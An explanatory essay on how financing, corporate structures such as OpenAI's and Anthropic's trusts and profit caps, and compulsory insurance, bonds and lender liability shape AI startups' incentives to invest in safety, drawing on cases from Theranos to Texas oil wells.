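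Suppose a second-phase trial costs $20 million and has an 8% chance of leading to a drug worth $200 million. The trial is worth $16 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the company should not run it. But managers who value keeping the company alive at $5 million will want to run it anyway. If the company has $10 million in the bank, it needs another $10 million, and investors may provide it because the trial is worth $16 million. If the company has only $2 million, no sensible investor will put in the other $18 million, because that is more than the trial is worth.

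A large cash reserve removes a check on managers. This could matter for AI startups, because a founder who receives $74 million at once can keep developing a product long after bad test results would have put off new investors. Investors can restore the check by paying in stages, provided they look at the results and don't share the founder's optimism.

The regulator's role here is essential. In the earlier example, the fund refused a safety programme that delayed the launch because customers might have gone to a rival. If every rival had to pass the same tests before selling anything, most of that risk would disappear, and a company that skipped the tests couldn't sell its product. Some medical AI products already need approval, which the founders interviewed by Winecoff and Watkins complained about, but most coding agents and voice generators don't.

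Approval is expensive, though. Estimates cited by Guedj and Scharfstein put the average cost of the three phases at about $125 million per drug in 2000 prices. Tests for an AI product could be much cheaper, but a company that had raised only the median seed round of $3 million couldn't afford anything close to $125 million. Drugs also change much less than software, which a developer may update every week.

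### Theranos and Uber

Investors sometimes neglect checks that would protect their own money. Theranos, a blood-testing startup, raised more than $700 million while exaggerating what its small machines could do with a few drops of blood. It ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' equipment. A representative of one family that invested $100 million later testified that they had feared losing their place in the deal if they investigated too much.

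Theranos also avoided most of the checks that drug companies face. American regulators generally didn't require approval for tests that laboratories developed and used themselves, so investors didn't have to wait for approval before the company started selling. In early 2016, after patients had relied on the results, federal inspectors found that problems at its California laboratory put patients in immediate danger.

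Uber's investors eventually used their power over the founder. Five large shareholders demanded Travis Kalanick's resignation in June 2017, four months after a former engineer publicly described sexual harassment at the company. By then, Uber was worth almost $70 billion and some of its worst practices were years old.

Replacing Kalanick did not solve Uber's safety problems. Later that year, the company reduced the number of safety operators in its self-driving test cars from two to one. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators blamed the operator, who had been watching a phone, but also found that Uber had assessed the risks and supervised its operators poorly.

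## Company structures that limit profit or investor control

Uber's investors replaced its founder, but the company still belonged to people who wanted it to grow. A few AI companies have tried from the start to limit what investors can earn or decide. They have used three methods, which the clinic assistant's founders could copy as follows.

| Device | At the clinic assistant company | Purpose |
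|---|---|---|
| Control by people without a financial stake | Doctors who own no shares appoint most of the directors | Decisions don't depend on who profits |
| A cap on investors' profit | Investors receive at most 20 times their money and a medical charity gets the rest | A rushed launch brings investors less |
| A legal form with a public purpose | The company becomes a public benefit corporation committed to safe medical advice | Directors must weigh patients' interests too |

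In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss examines all three structures and doubts that they reliably protect the public. OpenAI has used all three, and Anthropic has used all but the profit cap.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. Most board members held no stake in the business. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Press reports put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at 20 times.

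The level of the cap matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a $100 million fund, one startup returned $240 million, or 60 times what the fund had invested in it. A cap of 100 times would not have affected that return, but a cap of 20 times would have cut it to $80 million, and the whole fund would have lost money.

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed giving its nonprofit a large shareholding in place of full control. According to press reports, investors had made a $6.6 billion round conditional on a new structure without profit caps. AI researchers, former employees and legal scholars protested in a public letter, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to court. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. All the owners of the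 business now hold ordinary shares, so the profit caps appear to be gone, although critics say OpenAI has not disclosed the details.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust gradually gained the right to elect most of the board.

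Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who form a majority of the board |
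| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The trust's board majority is weak because it depends on a director the trust can't appoint alone. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If the trust's three directors wanted to stop a release and the other three wanted to go ahead, the deciding vote would belong to a director that committee had approved.

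Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make Anthropic's everyday decisions. If the trustees disagree with the directors, they have to remove them, and they may not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

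Anthropic's structure therefore protects the company from impatient investors much better than from its own founders. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which may weaken their financial motive to take risks but would not correct any overconfidence about those risks.

### Power without votes

Weiss's first objection is that directors who control every vote may still give in to the people and companies their startup depends on. Investors can refuse to fund the next round, a large technology company can withhold computing power, and a founder or a team of engineers can resign.

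Weiss illustrates this with a startup that is nearly out of cash. The people who control it care only about society's interests, and they want to add a safety feature that would make the product worth 10 points more to society. The investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately.

| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the controllers would do if left alone | What they do under pressure | Society's loss |
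|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the controllers give in despite being honest and having all the formal power, because a product without the feature is still better for society than no product. Only someone who would rather close the company than compromise could resist, and that person would also keep useful products from the public.

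The example assumes that the controllers believe the threat. An investor that lets a promising company fail loses its own money too, so the threat may be a bluff. The threat is more credible from a fund that has invested in twenty other companies than from an investor with most of its money in this one.

### Outsiders who know less

Outsiders with real power could still make poor decisions. Founders have usually spent years on their product, while an outside director sees it at board meetings. Weiss points out that such a director might block a harmless feature because they wrongly suspect that financial interests have influenced the founders' advice.

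How much this matters depends on the hazard. A director needs technical skill to judge whether an automated weapon might escape its operators' control, but anyone can see what the consequences would be. A program that picks songs is easy to understand, but its effect on culture is hard to judge. The clinic assistant's main hazard is medical, so an outside doctor could be better than its engineers at spotting a dangerous dose.

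The trustees of Anthropic's trust seem to have more expertise in policy than in technology. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic emphasised his background in law, governance and international affairs. The economist Ben Bernanke has also joined. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. But the trust's job is to choose and advise directors, who could have the technical knowledge that the trustees lack.

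Knowing a product well also doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. The Utah business owners knew their firms better than any outsider but kept overestimating their sales. Weiss counts honestly underestimating a risk as a failure of competence, so an overconfident founder could be less competent in this sense than an outsider who knows less about the product.

### What profit caps do to investors

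A profit cap affects only investors who mainly want a financial return from their shares. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, according to PitchBook data cited by Weiss. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. A cloud company with capped shares could still push a startup to launch early because a popular product would use more of the cloud company's servers.

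Caps can also turn investors against safety spending that would pay for itself. In another of Weiss's examples, two shareholders each own half of a startup worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise that value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. It adds $5 million on average, so a shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million. The table shows the outcome for a shareholder with a cap.

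| Cap on the payout | Without the feature | If the feature fails to pay | If it pays | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

Under the $50 million cap, the shareholder can lose from the feature but can't gain, so has a financial reason to oppose it. More generally, caps may make investors less willing to give up value now for larger gains later.

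The same arithmetic can favour safety. If the gamble were to skip the tests and launch early, with the same two possible results, the shareholder with the $50 million cap would also oppose it, while the one without a cap would support it. A cap near the expected payout discourages all gambles, including those that critics accuse venture funds of encouraging. At a startup where the careful choice is usually less risky financially, such a cap could do more good than harm.

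### What the legal form adds

Weiss thinks Anthropic and OpenAI worried too much that ordinary company law would stop directors from putting safety ahead of profit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can pay for safety if they believe an unsafe product would be bad for business in the long run. Courts rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest. Venture investors also seldom sue founders, because other founders might then refuse their money.

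Becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't force a company's directors to be careful. Courts will accept almost any balance between profit, the stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as long as informed and disinterested directors chose it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the purpose, and according to the public letter about OpenAI, nobody was known to have tried in Delaware.

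Weiss's argument works best for precautions that protect the company as well as the public, and is weaker when the harm is one the company would never pay for. In the earlier example of a possible $2 billion disaster, the safety step cost the company $7 million and saved it only $0.4 million. Directors of an ordinary corporation would struggle to justify that as a good investment. If they admitted taking the step for the public's sake, they could in theory be in breach of their duty to shareholders, and an investor's promise not to sue would not protect them. Directors of a public benefit corporation could defend the decision openly, though they would not have to make it.

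### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI's structure gave the board the legal power to do this and gave Microsoft, the largest investor, no vote.

Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team. Almost all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and some investors considered writing down their stakes to zero. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

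This closely fits Weiss's account of informal power. The board controlled the votes, but Microsoft supplied the money and computing power, and the employees could take their knowledge elsewhere. The profit caps didn't prevent the revolt, even though they applied to employees as well as investors. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

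The episode is less useful as a test of safety decisions. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but didn't accuse him of releasing anything dangerous. Employees may have rebelled because the board explained so little. They might have reacted differently if it had kept Altman, delayed one product and justified the delay with test results. Weiss also warns against generalizing from two unusual companies, and bases the argument mainly on theory.

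### Where a structure might still help

A structure that doesn't hold up in ordinary disputes could still matter in a few large decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust is meant to balance profit and public benefit "at key junctures" whose effects reach far beyond the company. The clearest example is selling a company. Weiss accepts that once directors of an ordinary corporation have decided to sell it for cash, they generally can't consider anyone's interests but the shareholders'. Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they had thought he would run the site badly. If the startup selling the clinic assistant were a public benefit corporation and its highest bidder planned to drop the safety tests, its directors could choose another buyer.

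An unusual structure may also deter the investors most likely to cause trouble. Weiss counts lost investors as a drawback, but a fund that refuses to invest because doctors can delay a launch might have opposed the delay later. Anthropic's first two large rounds, of $124 million and $580 million, were led by people known for their concern about catastrophic AI risk, not by ordinary venture funds. But sharing a company's mission doesn't make an investor careful. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led the second round, admitted that he spent no time managing risk at FTX, the exchange he founded.

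Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring argued instead that its existing structure gave public officials enforcement power. State attorneys general oversee nonprofits but have no such role at public benefit corporations, and an ordinary startup could have made the same changes without consulting them. In a public letter, opponents including three Nobel laureates therefore asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and the two officials then said they would not object.

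It is hard to tell how much the attorneys general achieved, because OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and weeks of public criticism. The investors still seem to have got rid of the caps. Weiss cites scholars who say that attorneys general often lack the money and staff to supervise nonprofits closely. Attorneys general may have the most influence when a famous company needs to change its structure, and much less when it is deciding how long to test a new model.

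### Whether a small startup could adopt any of this

OpenAI and Anthropic could demand unusual terms because investors were very eager to fund their founders. A typical startup has much less bargaining power. Venture investors meet dozens of companies for every one they fund, and an unfamiliar structure gives them an easy reason to turn a company down.

A profit cap would probably be the hardest structure to adopt, since a venture fund relies on a few big winners to make up for its other investments. Skilled employees might also prefer a rival's uncapped shares to the startup's capped ones, or ask for higher salaries. OpenAI's earlier legal form, the limited liability company, creates tax problems for many venture funds and doesn't fit the standard contracts most startups use.

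Becoming a public benefit corporation is easier because most ordinary company law still applies, but it has been rare. In a 2021 study cited by Weiss, Michael Dorff and colleagues counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019. Venture funds made about 50,000 investments in the same period, so the share was roughly 1.4%, though the comparison is approximate because some of the 707 came from other kinds of investors. The figures also don't show whether investors refused to fund such companies or few founders wanted to start one, and they end before OpenAI and Anthropic made the form famous.

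Startups can give control to outsiders on a smaller scale. Weiss suggests that professional overseers could serve many startups at once, which would cost each one less than its own trust. The clinic assistant's founders could let an outside doctor veto any new version that fails an agreed test. They could write this veto into an ordinary company's charter, much as investors already reserve a veto over certain decisions.

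Investors might want a lower price in return for accepting the veto. If it reduced the company's pre-money valuation from $18.4 million to $15 million, the founders would have to sell about 17% of the company instead of 14% to raise a $3 million seed round. They would also need to ensure that they could not dismiss the doctor after an unwelcome result. Even then, the veto would be weakest when the company was running out of cash, because the doctor would have to choose between approving a flawed product and closing a company that some clinics already relied on.

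## Compulsory insurance, bonds and lender liability

A doctor who can veto a release has no money at stake if the clinic assistant hurts somebody. A government could make an insurer or a bank pay for the harm when the startup can't afford to. The insurer or bank would then have a financial reason to check the product, and could charge the startup more or refuse to deal with it.

Under compulsory insurance, a company can't operate until it has bought cover up to a set amount, as most car owners must. A bond is a promise by another firm, called a surety, to pay if the company fails to meet an obligation. The surety can try to recover the money from the company, so it checks the company's finances and record first. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions*, an oil firm can choose between a bond, a letter of credit from a bank and a cash deposit. If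 a bonded firm abandons a well, the commission's bond form requires the surety either to plug it, at a cost of up to the bond's face amount, or to pay damages. Lender liability makes a bank pay to clean up after a business it has lent to, so the bank has a reason to ask about hazards before it lends.

In the earlier example, a developer that could pay at most $50 million turned down a $7 million safety step that would have cut its chance of causing $2 billion of harm from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims.

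| Compulsory cover | Premium without the step | Premium with the step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| $300 million | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| $875 million | $8.75 million | $1.75 million | $7.0 million |
| $2,000 million | $20.0 million | $4.0 million | $16.0 million |

The step lowers the premium by 0.8% of the cover, so it pays for itself once the cover reaches $875 million ($7 million divided by 0.8%). If the company also counts the $50 million of its own that it would lose, $825 million of cover is enough. Either way, the insurer has to know that the company has taken the step and lower the premium for it.

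### How an insurer can reduce harm

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else bears the loss. This is called moral hazard. Suppose the clinic assistant has a 2% chance each year of injuring a patient and owing $3 million in damages, and a better filter would cut that to 0.5%. An uninsured company that could afford the damages would pay up to $45,000 a year for the filter. If the company buys full cover at a fixed price, the filter no longer saves it anything in damages.

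An insurer can restore the incentive by testing the assistant and taking $45,000 off the premium of a company that installs the filter. It can also make the company pay the first part of any claim, but that works less well here because a company that must pay the first $500,000 saves only $7,500 a year by installing the filter.

Inspection lets the insurer check whether the company keeps its promises. It could ask for complaints and error rates every month, or test the assistant with its own questions without warning. Exclusions let it refuse to pay for certain harm, such as injuries caused by a version that nobody tested. But exclusions protect the insurer better than they protect patients, who may be unable to make either the startup or its insurer pay. The insurer's strongest tool is refusing cover, since a company that must have insurance and can't get it has to fix its product or close.

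Insurers sometimes pay for safety improvements that no single customer would. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours' homes. The owner gets only part of that benefit, while an insurer that covers most of the street gets much more of it. American car insurers also funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

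In an earlier paper, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. He sees the most room for improvement where companies take too little care because they can't pay for the harm they might cause, are racing competitors or underestimate rare disasters. He sees less room where customers notice faults and leave.

### Texas oil wells

Oil firms are supposed to plug a well when they finish with it, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a small firm may prefer to go out of business and leave the well to the state. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law that made it harder for firms to do this. The law, passed in June 2001, required oil and gas firms to provide a bond or a similar guarantee from March 2002. The price of the guarantee depended on a firm's safety record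 and its ability to pay for environmental damage (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose a later one. Firms with different months were similar in output and number of leases. In September 2002, some firms already needed a bond while similar firms didn't. Comparing firms in the same month separates the effect of the rule from changes in the oil price.

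The table shows the share of firms that left the industry each year, as calculated in Boomhower's online appendix. It covers firms that were producing before 1997, and each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
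| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The rule drove out small firms and hardly affected the largest. Most of the businesses were very small. The smallest fifth took in less than about $27,000 a year, and the cutoff for the largest fifth was only about $1 million. The rule raised the exit rate in Texas by 7.5 percentage points relative to neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change and saw no jump in exits.

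Among the smallest 80% of firms, oil and gas output fell by about 5% when the rule reached them. Licence renewals in the surrounding years had no clear effect on output. Many leases changed hands instead of shutting down. New operators took over 12.8% of the most productive leases held by the smallest 60% of firms that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the production that small firms lost moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

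Firms leaving the industry went from abandoning about 0.08 unplugged wells for every lease they operated to about 0.025. The total fell from about 16 abandoned wells a month to three, partly because fewer firms left in later years. Boomhower estimates, using many strong assumptions, that each abandoned well does $119,900 of damage, mostly to groundwater, so 13 fewer wells a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year.

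Firms also became more careful while they were still operating. Among the smallest 80% of firms, violations of rules on water protection and plugging fell by a third per lease. Well blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig statewide, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exits because it compares the years before and after the law passed and doesn't use the renewal months. However, the other rules Texas changed at the time were mainly procedural.

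The Texas case shows that requiring small firms to prove they can pay can prevent harm. But plugging a well is a predictable job that cost the state about $14,300 on average, and a surety can look up how many wells a firm has and whether it has broken the rules. The AI developer in the $7 million example has no comparable record, and the disaster it might cause would cost as much as plugging about 140,000 wells.

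Firms may also escape a liability by selling the asset that carries it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), a study of the whole United States, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Wells that changed hands produced about as much as others in later years, but their owners were less likely to plug them. An AI company could likewise sell a risky product to a company with no assets, unless the buyer also had to insure it.

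### Leaking fuel tanks

A firm might become safer because it has insurance or because its insurer charges less for safer equipment. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, tested the second explanation using petrol stations in three states in the American Midwest. Federal rules already required owners of underground fuel tanks there to have cover, normally at least $1 million for each leak.

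Michigan, Illinois and Indiana at first provided the cover through state funds, which charged every owner the same small fee however old or leaky the tanks were. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Owners in all three states therefore had cover throughout, but its price began to depend on risk only in Michigan.

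The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* lists one insurer's prices. A new double-walled tank cost $185 a year to insure, and a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks saved a station about $3,300 a year. A past leak or spill raised the premium by 10% to 20%.

The table shows the average number of leaks a year for every 100 stations that stayed open throughout the study.

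| State | 1990 to 1994 | 1996 to 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 8.08 | 3.51 | −57% |
| Illinois | 6.27 | 3.72 | −41% |
| Indiana | 6.04 | 3.84 | −36% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998, but they fell most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan's change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs, including the effect of stations that closed. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. The rest arose because the stations that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leak, although the overall closure rate was almost the same in both states.

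Michigan began with more old tanks, so the federal deadline might have reduced its leaks more even without private insurance, but catching up alone wouldn't explain why its leak rate ended below its neighbours'. Owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they faced fines of $11,000 a day for doing so, and inspectors checked the ground whenever a station closed or replaced a tank.

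Insurers could price this risk because a tank's age and material largely determine whether it will leak, and both are easy to check. They have no comparable way to predict whether the filter on a medical chatbot will fail. The filter's age is a poor guide to its quality, and a change to the underlying model can make last month's test result useless.

### Lenders who pay for pollution

Evidence on lenders comes from a law that reduced their liability. In 1990 a federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled that a lender could be made to pay for cleaning up a borrower's polluted site if the lender was in a position to influence how the borrower handled waste. In 1996 Congress limited this liability to lenders that took part in running the business. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) compared plants in those three states, where lenders gained the most protection,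 with plants elsewhere.

After the change, plants in the three states increased pollution at their own sites by 13.7% relative to the others and were 17.5% more likely to break at least one environmental rule. Production didn't change, so higher output doesn't explain the increase. Air pollution that the cleanup law didn't cover also stayed the same. The increase was larger at firms with heavy debts and firms close to bankruptcy, whose lenders had the most reason to watch them.

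A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), puts the fall in investment in pollution control at 14.7%. It also finds that lenders who face more liability charge borrowers more. They may also lend for shorter periods, which would let them check a borrower more often before renewing its loan.

Bellon's results suggest that for industrial plants, the bank's influence over the borrower mattered more than the higher price of loans. Some economists had predicted the opposite, because a bank that might have to pay for a cleanup charges more for loans, which leaves the borrower less money for safety equipment. The higher price could matter more for a startup that is already short of cash.

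Lender liability would also miss many AI startups, because most of their money comes from selling shares. Venture funds have the same kind of influence as these banks, through conditions on the next round, but making them liable would weaken the limited liability that protects shareholders. A bank can also take over a factory or land if the borrower fails, while a failed clinic assistant company may leave little besides a customer list.

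### Nuclear power and computer security

Supporters and critics of AI insurance both look to other technologies for evidence, and supporters often cite American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders and now part of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Each company had reason to want strict inspections, because it would pay part of the cost of an accident at another company's plant and suffer from the public reaction.

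Serious safety incidents then fell by more than 90% while plants produced more energy, and Trout credits insurers with part of this improvement. He also points out that insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The mutual mainly covers power companies' own losses, such as plant damage, which they already had reason to prevent. A separate pool of insurers covers harm to the public. Nuclear plants also change slowly, and inspectors can visit all of them.

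Computer security is the critics' main example. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this didn't happen. Most insurers sent customers long questionnaires but set prices mainly by revenue and industry. A company could truthfully say it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, and one that improved its security often paid the same premium.

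Cyber insurers had little data because companies left many attacks unreported and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Many customers also relied on the same few cloud companies and operating systems, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers responded by excluding some of the largest risks and limiting how much cover they sold.

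Insurers sometimes had a reason to keep themselves and their customers from learning what went wrong in an attack, because a written account could help victims sue. Trout accepts that some insurers hired lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. This lowered the chance of paying damages but made the next attack harder to prevent.

The record has improved somewhat. Insurers now often require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make it standard. Trout adds that some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously. Neither source measures how many attacks these changes prevented, so the case for cyber insurance is much less certain than for tank insurance.

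AI has much in common with computer security. The technology changes quickly, companies rarely publish their failures, and many products use the same few models. If 500 startups rent one model and it develops a fault, their insurer could face 500 claims. That is a reason to limit cover, but it could also lead the insurer to test the shared model more thoroughly than any one startup would.

### AI insurance in 2026

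A startup may already have some protection through an ordinary liability, cyber or professional policy that doesn't mention AI. Insurers have begun to remove this protection. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. A startup that renews its policy without reading the changes could lose cover for its main product.

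Specialist firms, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offer policies written for AI or help other insurers price them. Their customers are often young software companies trying to reassure large clients, so these insurers have a commercial reason to test products. Most advertised limits have ranged from a few million dollars to about $50 million. That could compensate several injured patients, but with that much cover, the safety step in the $7 million example would save the developer only $0.4 million.

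The largest developers can buy more cover, but still too little for a catastrophe. The press reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although sources disagreed about the figure. Even with that much cover, taking the step would reduce the developer's premium by only $2.4 million.

A rich company can avoid outside insurers by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. A captive can set money aside for accidents, but its staff work for the company they are supposed to check, and it gains nothing from making the rest of the industry safer.

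Some insurers may also be covering AI catastrophes without realising it, because their policies neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Trout compares this with terrorism cover before September 2001. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then quickly cut back terrorism cover, and some building projects stopped because banks wouldn't lend without it.

### The case for a narrow mandate

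Trout, whose employer could benefit if insurance played a larger role, wants to make it compulsory only for a few leading developers and only for catastrophes. The requirement would exclude ordinary faults because customers and existing policies already put some pressure on companies to fix them. Developers also could not rely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

He would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer voluntarily. Members would pay premiums according to their risk and how much they used their systems, and no single member would control the board. If that failed, the government could require cover and make insurers provide it through a joint company. With only one specialist insurer, developers couldn't choose the insurer that inspected them least.

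Under Friedman's proposal to share the bill for disasters, no single company would gain enough from the safety step to pay for it. A mutual could solve this problem. If it covered the full $2 billion, it would save $16 million in expected claims when the developer took the step. It could offer the developer a $10 million discount for doing so, and both would be better off.

These measures work only if someone can make the company pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments by outside experts, warns that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. An insurer that never expects to pay for a catastrophe has no reason to prevent one. Trout therefore supports making developers liable for certain catastrophes without requiring victims to prove negligence. California's SB 53 doesn't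 do this. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law's main penalties are fines of up to $1 million.

Critics doubt that insurers can price the risk. If the insurer in the $7 million example thought the danger was a tenth of its real size, the safety step would reduce the premium on $875 million of cover by only $0.7 million, and the company would decline the step. Trout replies that insurers can test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant, and that they have priced other catastrophes fairly well when they knew they were covering them. Tests can show how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose, but they are much less reliable for estimating the chance that somebody will use a model to make a weapon.

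Trout also argues that even roughly priced insurance would slow the industry down, because premiums would rise as companies released more systems to more people. This is plausible, but if premiums depended only on the scale of release, a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one operating at the same scale. Such premiums might limit AI companies' activity without making them more careful.

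The other main objection is that insurers would not test AI systems properly. Testing takes skilled staff, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market may send a questionnaire instead. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require tests, audits and reports of harm directly. Trout agrees that insurance should be supported by public rules, including disclosure of incidents, so he and his critics disagree mostly about how much insurers would add.

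Even a well-run mutual would run out of money in the largest disasters. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by employees of a Japanese insurer, proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks. A court could add these damages when a company caused a small accident that might easily have become a catastrophe, so that the company would pay for the risk it had created while it still had money. But some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first, and a startup could be unable to pay even the punitive damages.

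### What a requirement would do to small developers

A narrow mandate would still leave most small developers with no duty to prove that they could pay for harm, while a broad one could keep many of them out of the market. In the $7 million example, the safety step and the premium for $875 million of cover together cost $8.75 million. That is 45% of a median Series A round and more than a company with a median seed round of $3 million could afford.

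Keeping a company out is sometimes the right result. With the safety step, the release costs society $11 million, including the expected harm. If it brings customers and the company only $5 million in total benefits, it shouldn't go ahead. But if it brings $15 million in benefits and the company receives only $6 million of that as profit, the company can't afford the release, even though its total benefits exceed its cost to society.

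Real insurance also costs more than the expected claims. An insurer that covers a rare disaster must hold a large reserve because the disaster could happen at any time. If the insurer charges 1% of the cover for holding that reserve, the premium in the example rises from $1.75 million to $10.5 million, even after the company has taken the safety step. A company that can't get a policy or a bond might have to deposit cash instead. If its cost of capital is 10% a year, a $5 million deposit costs it $500,000 a year.

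Checking a product also costs about the same whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. If an insurer passed on $100,000 in testing costs, the charge would equal 3% of a median seed round for a startup but hardly matter to a large company. Insurers could reduce this cost by testing a rented model once, then checking only what each startup had changed.

The exits in Texas helped the environment partly because larger firms with better records took over the leases. Nobody has shown that large AI developers are safer than small ones selling the same product, so driving out startups might do less for safety. It could also leave clinics with fewer suppliers.

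A government could soften the effect by basing the required cover on the possible harm. A startup whose product tidies meeting notes might need none. The clinic assistant company might need $3 million of cover while it served ten clinics and $60 million once it served 200, when it would have more revenue to pay for it. Increasing cover with the number of customers wouldn't work for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, because the first customer could do as much damage as the thousandth.

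## Customer contracts, supplier terms and certification

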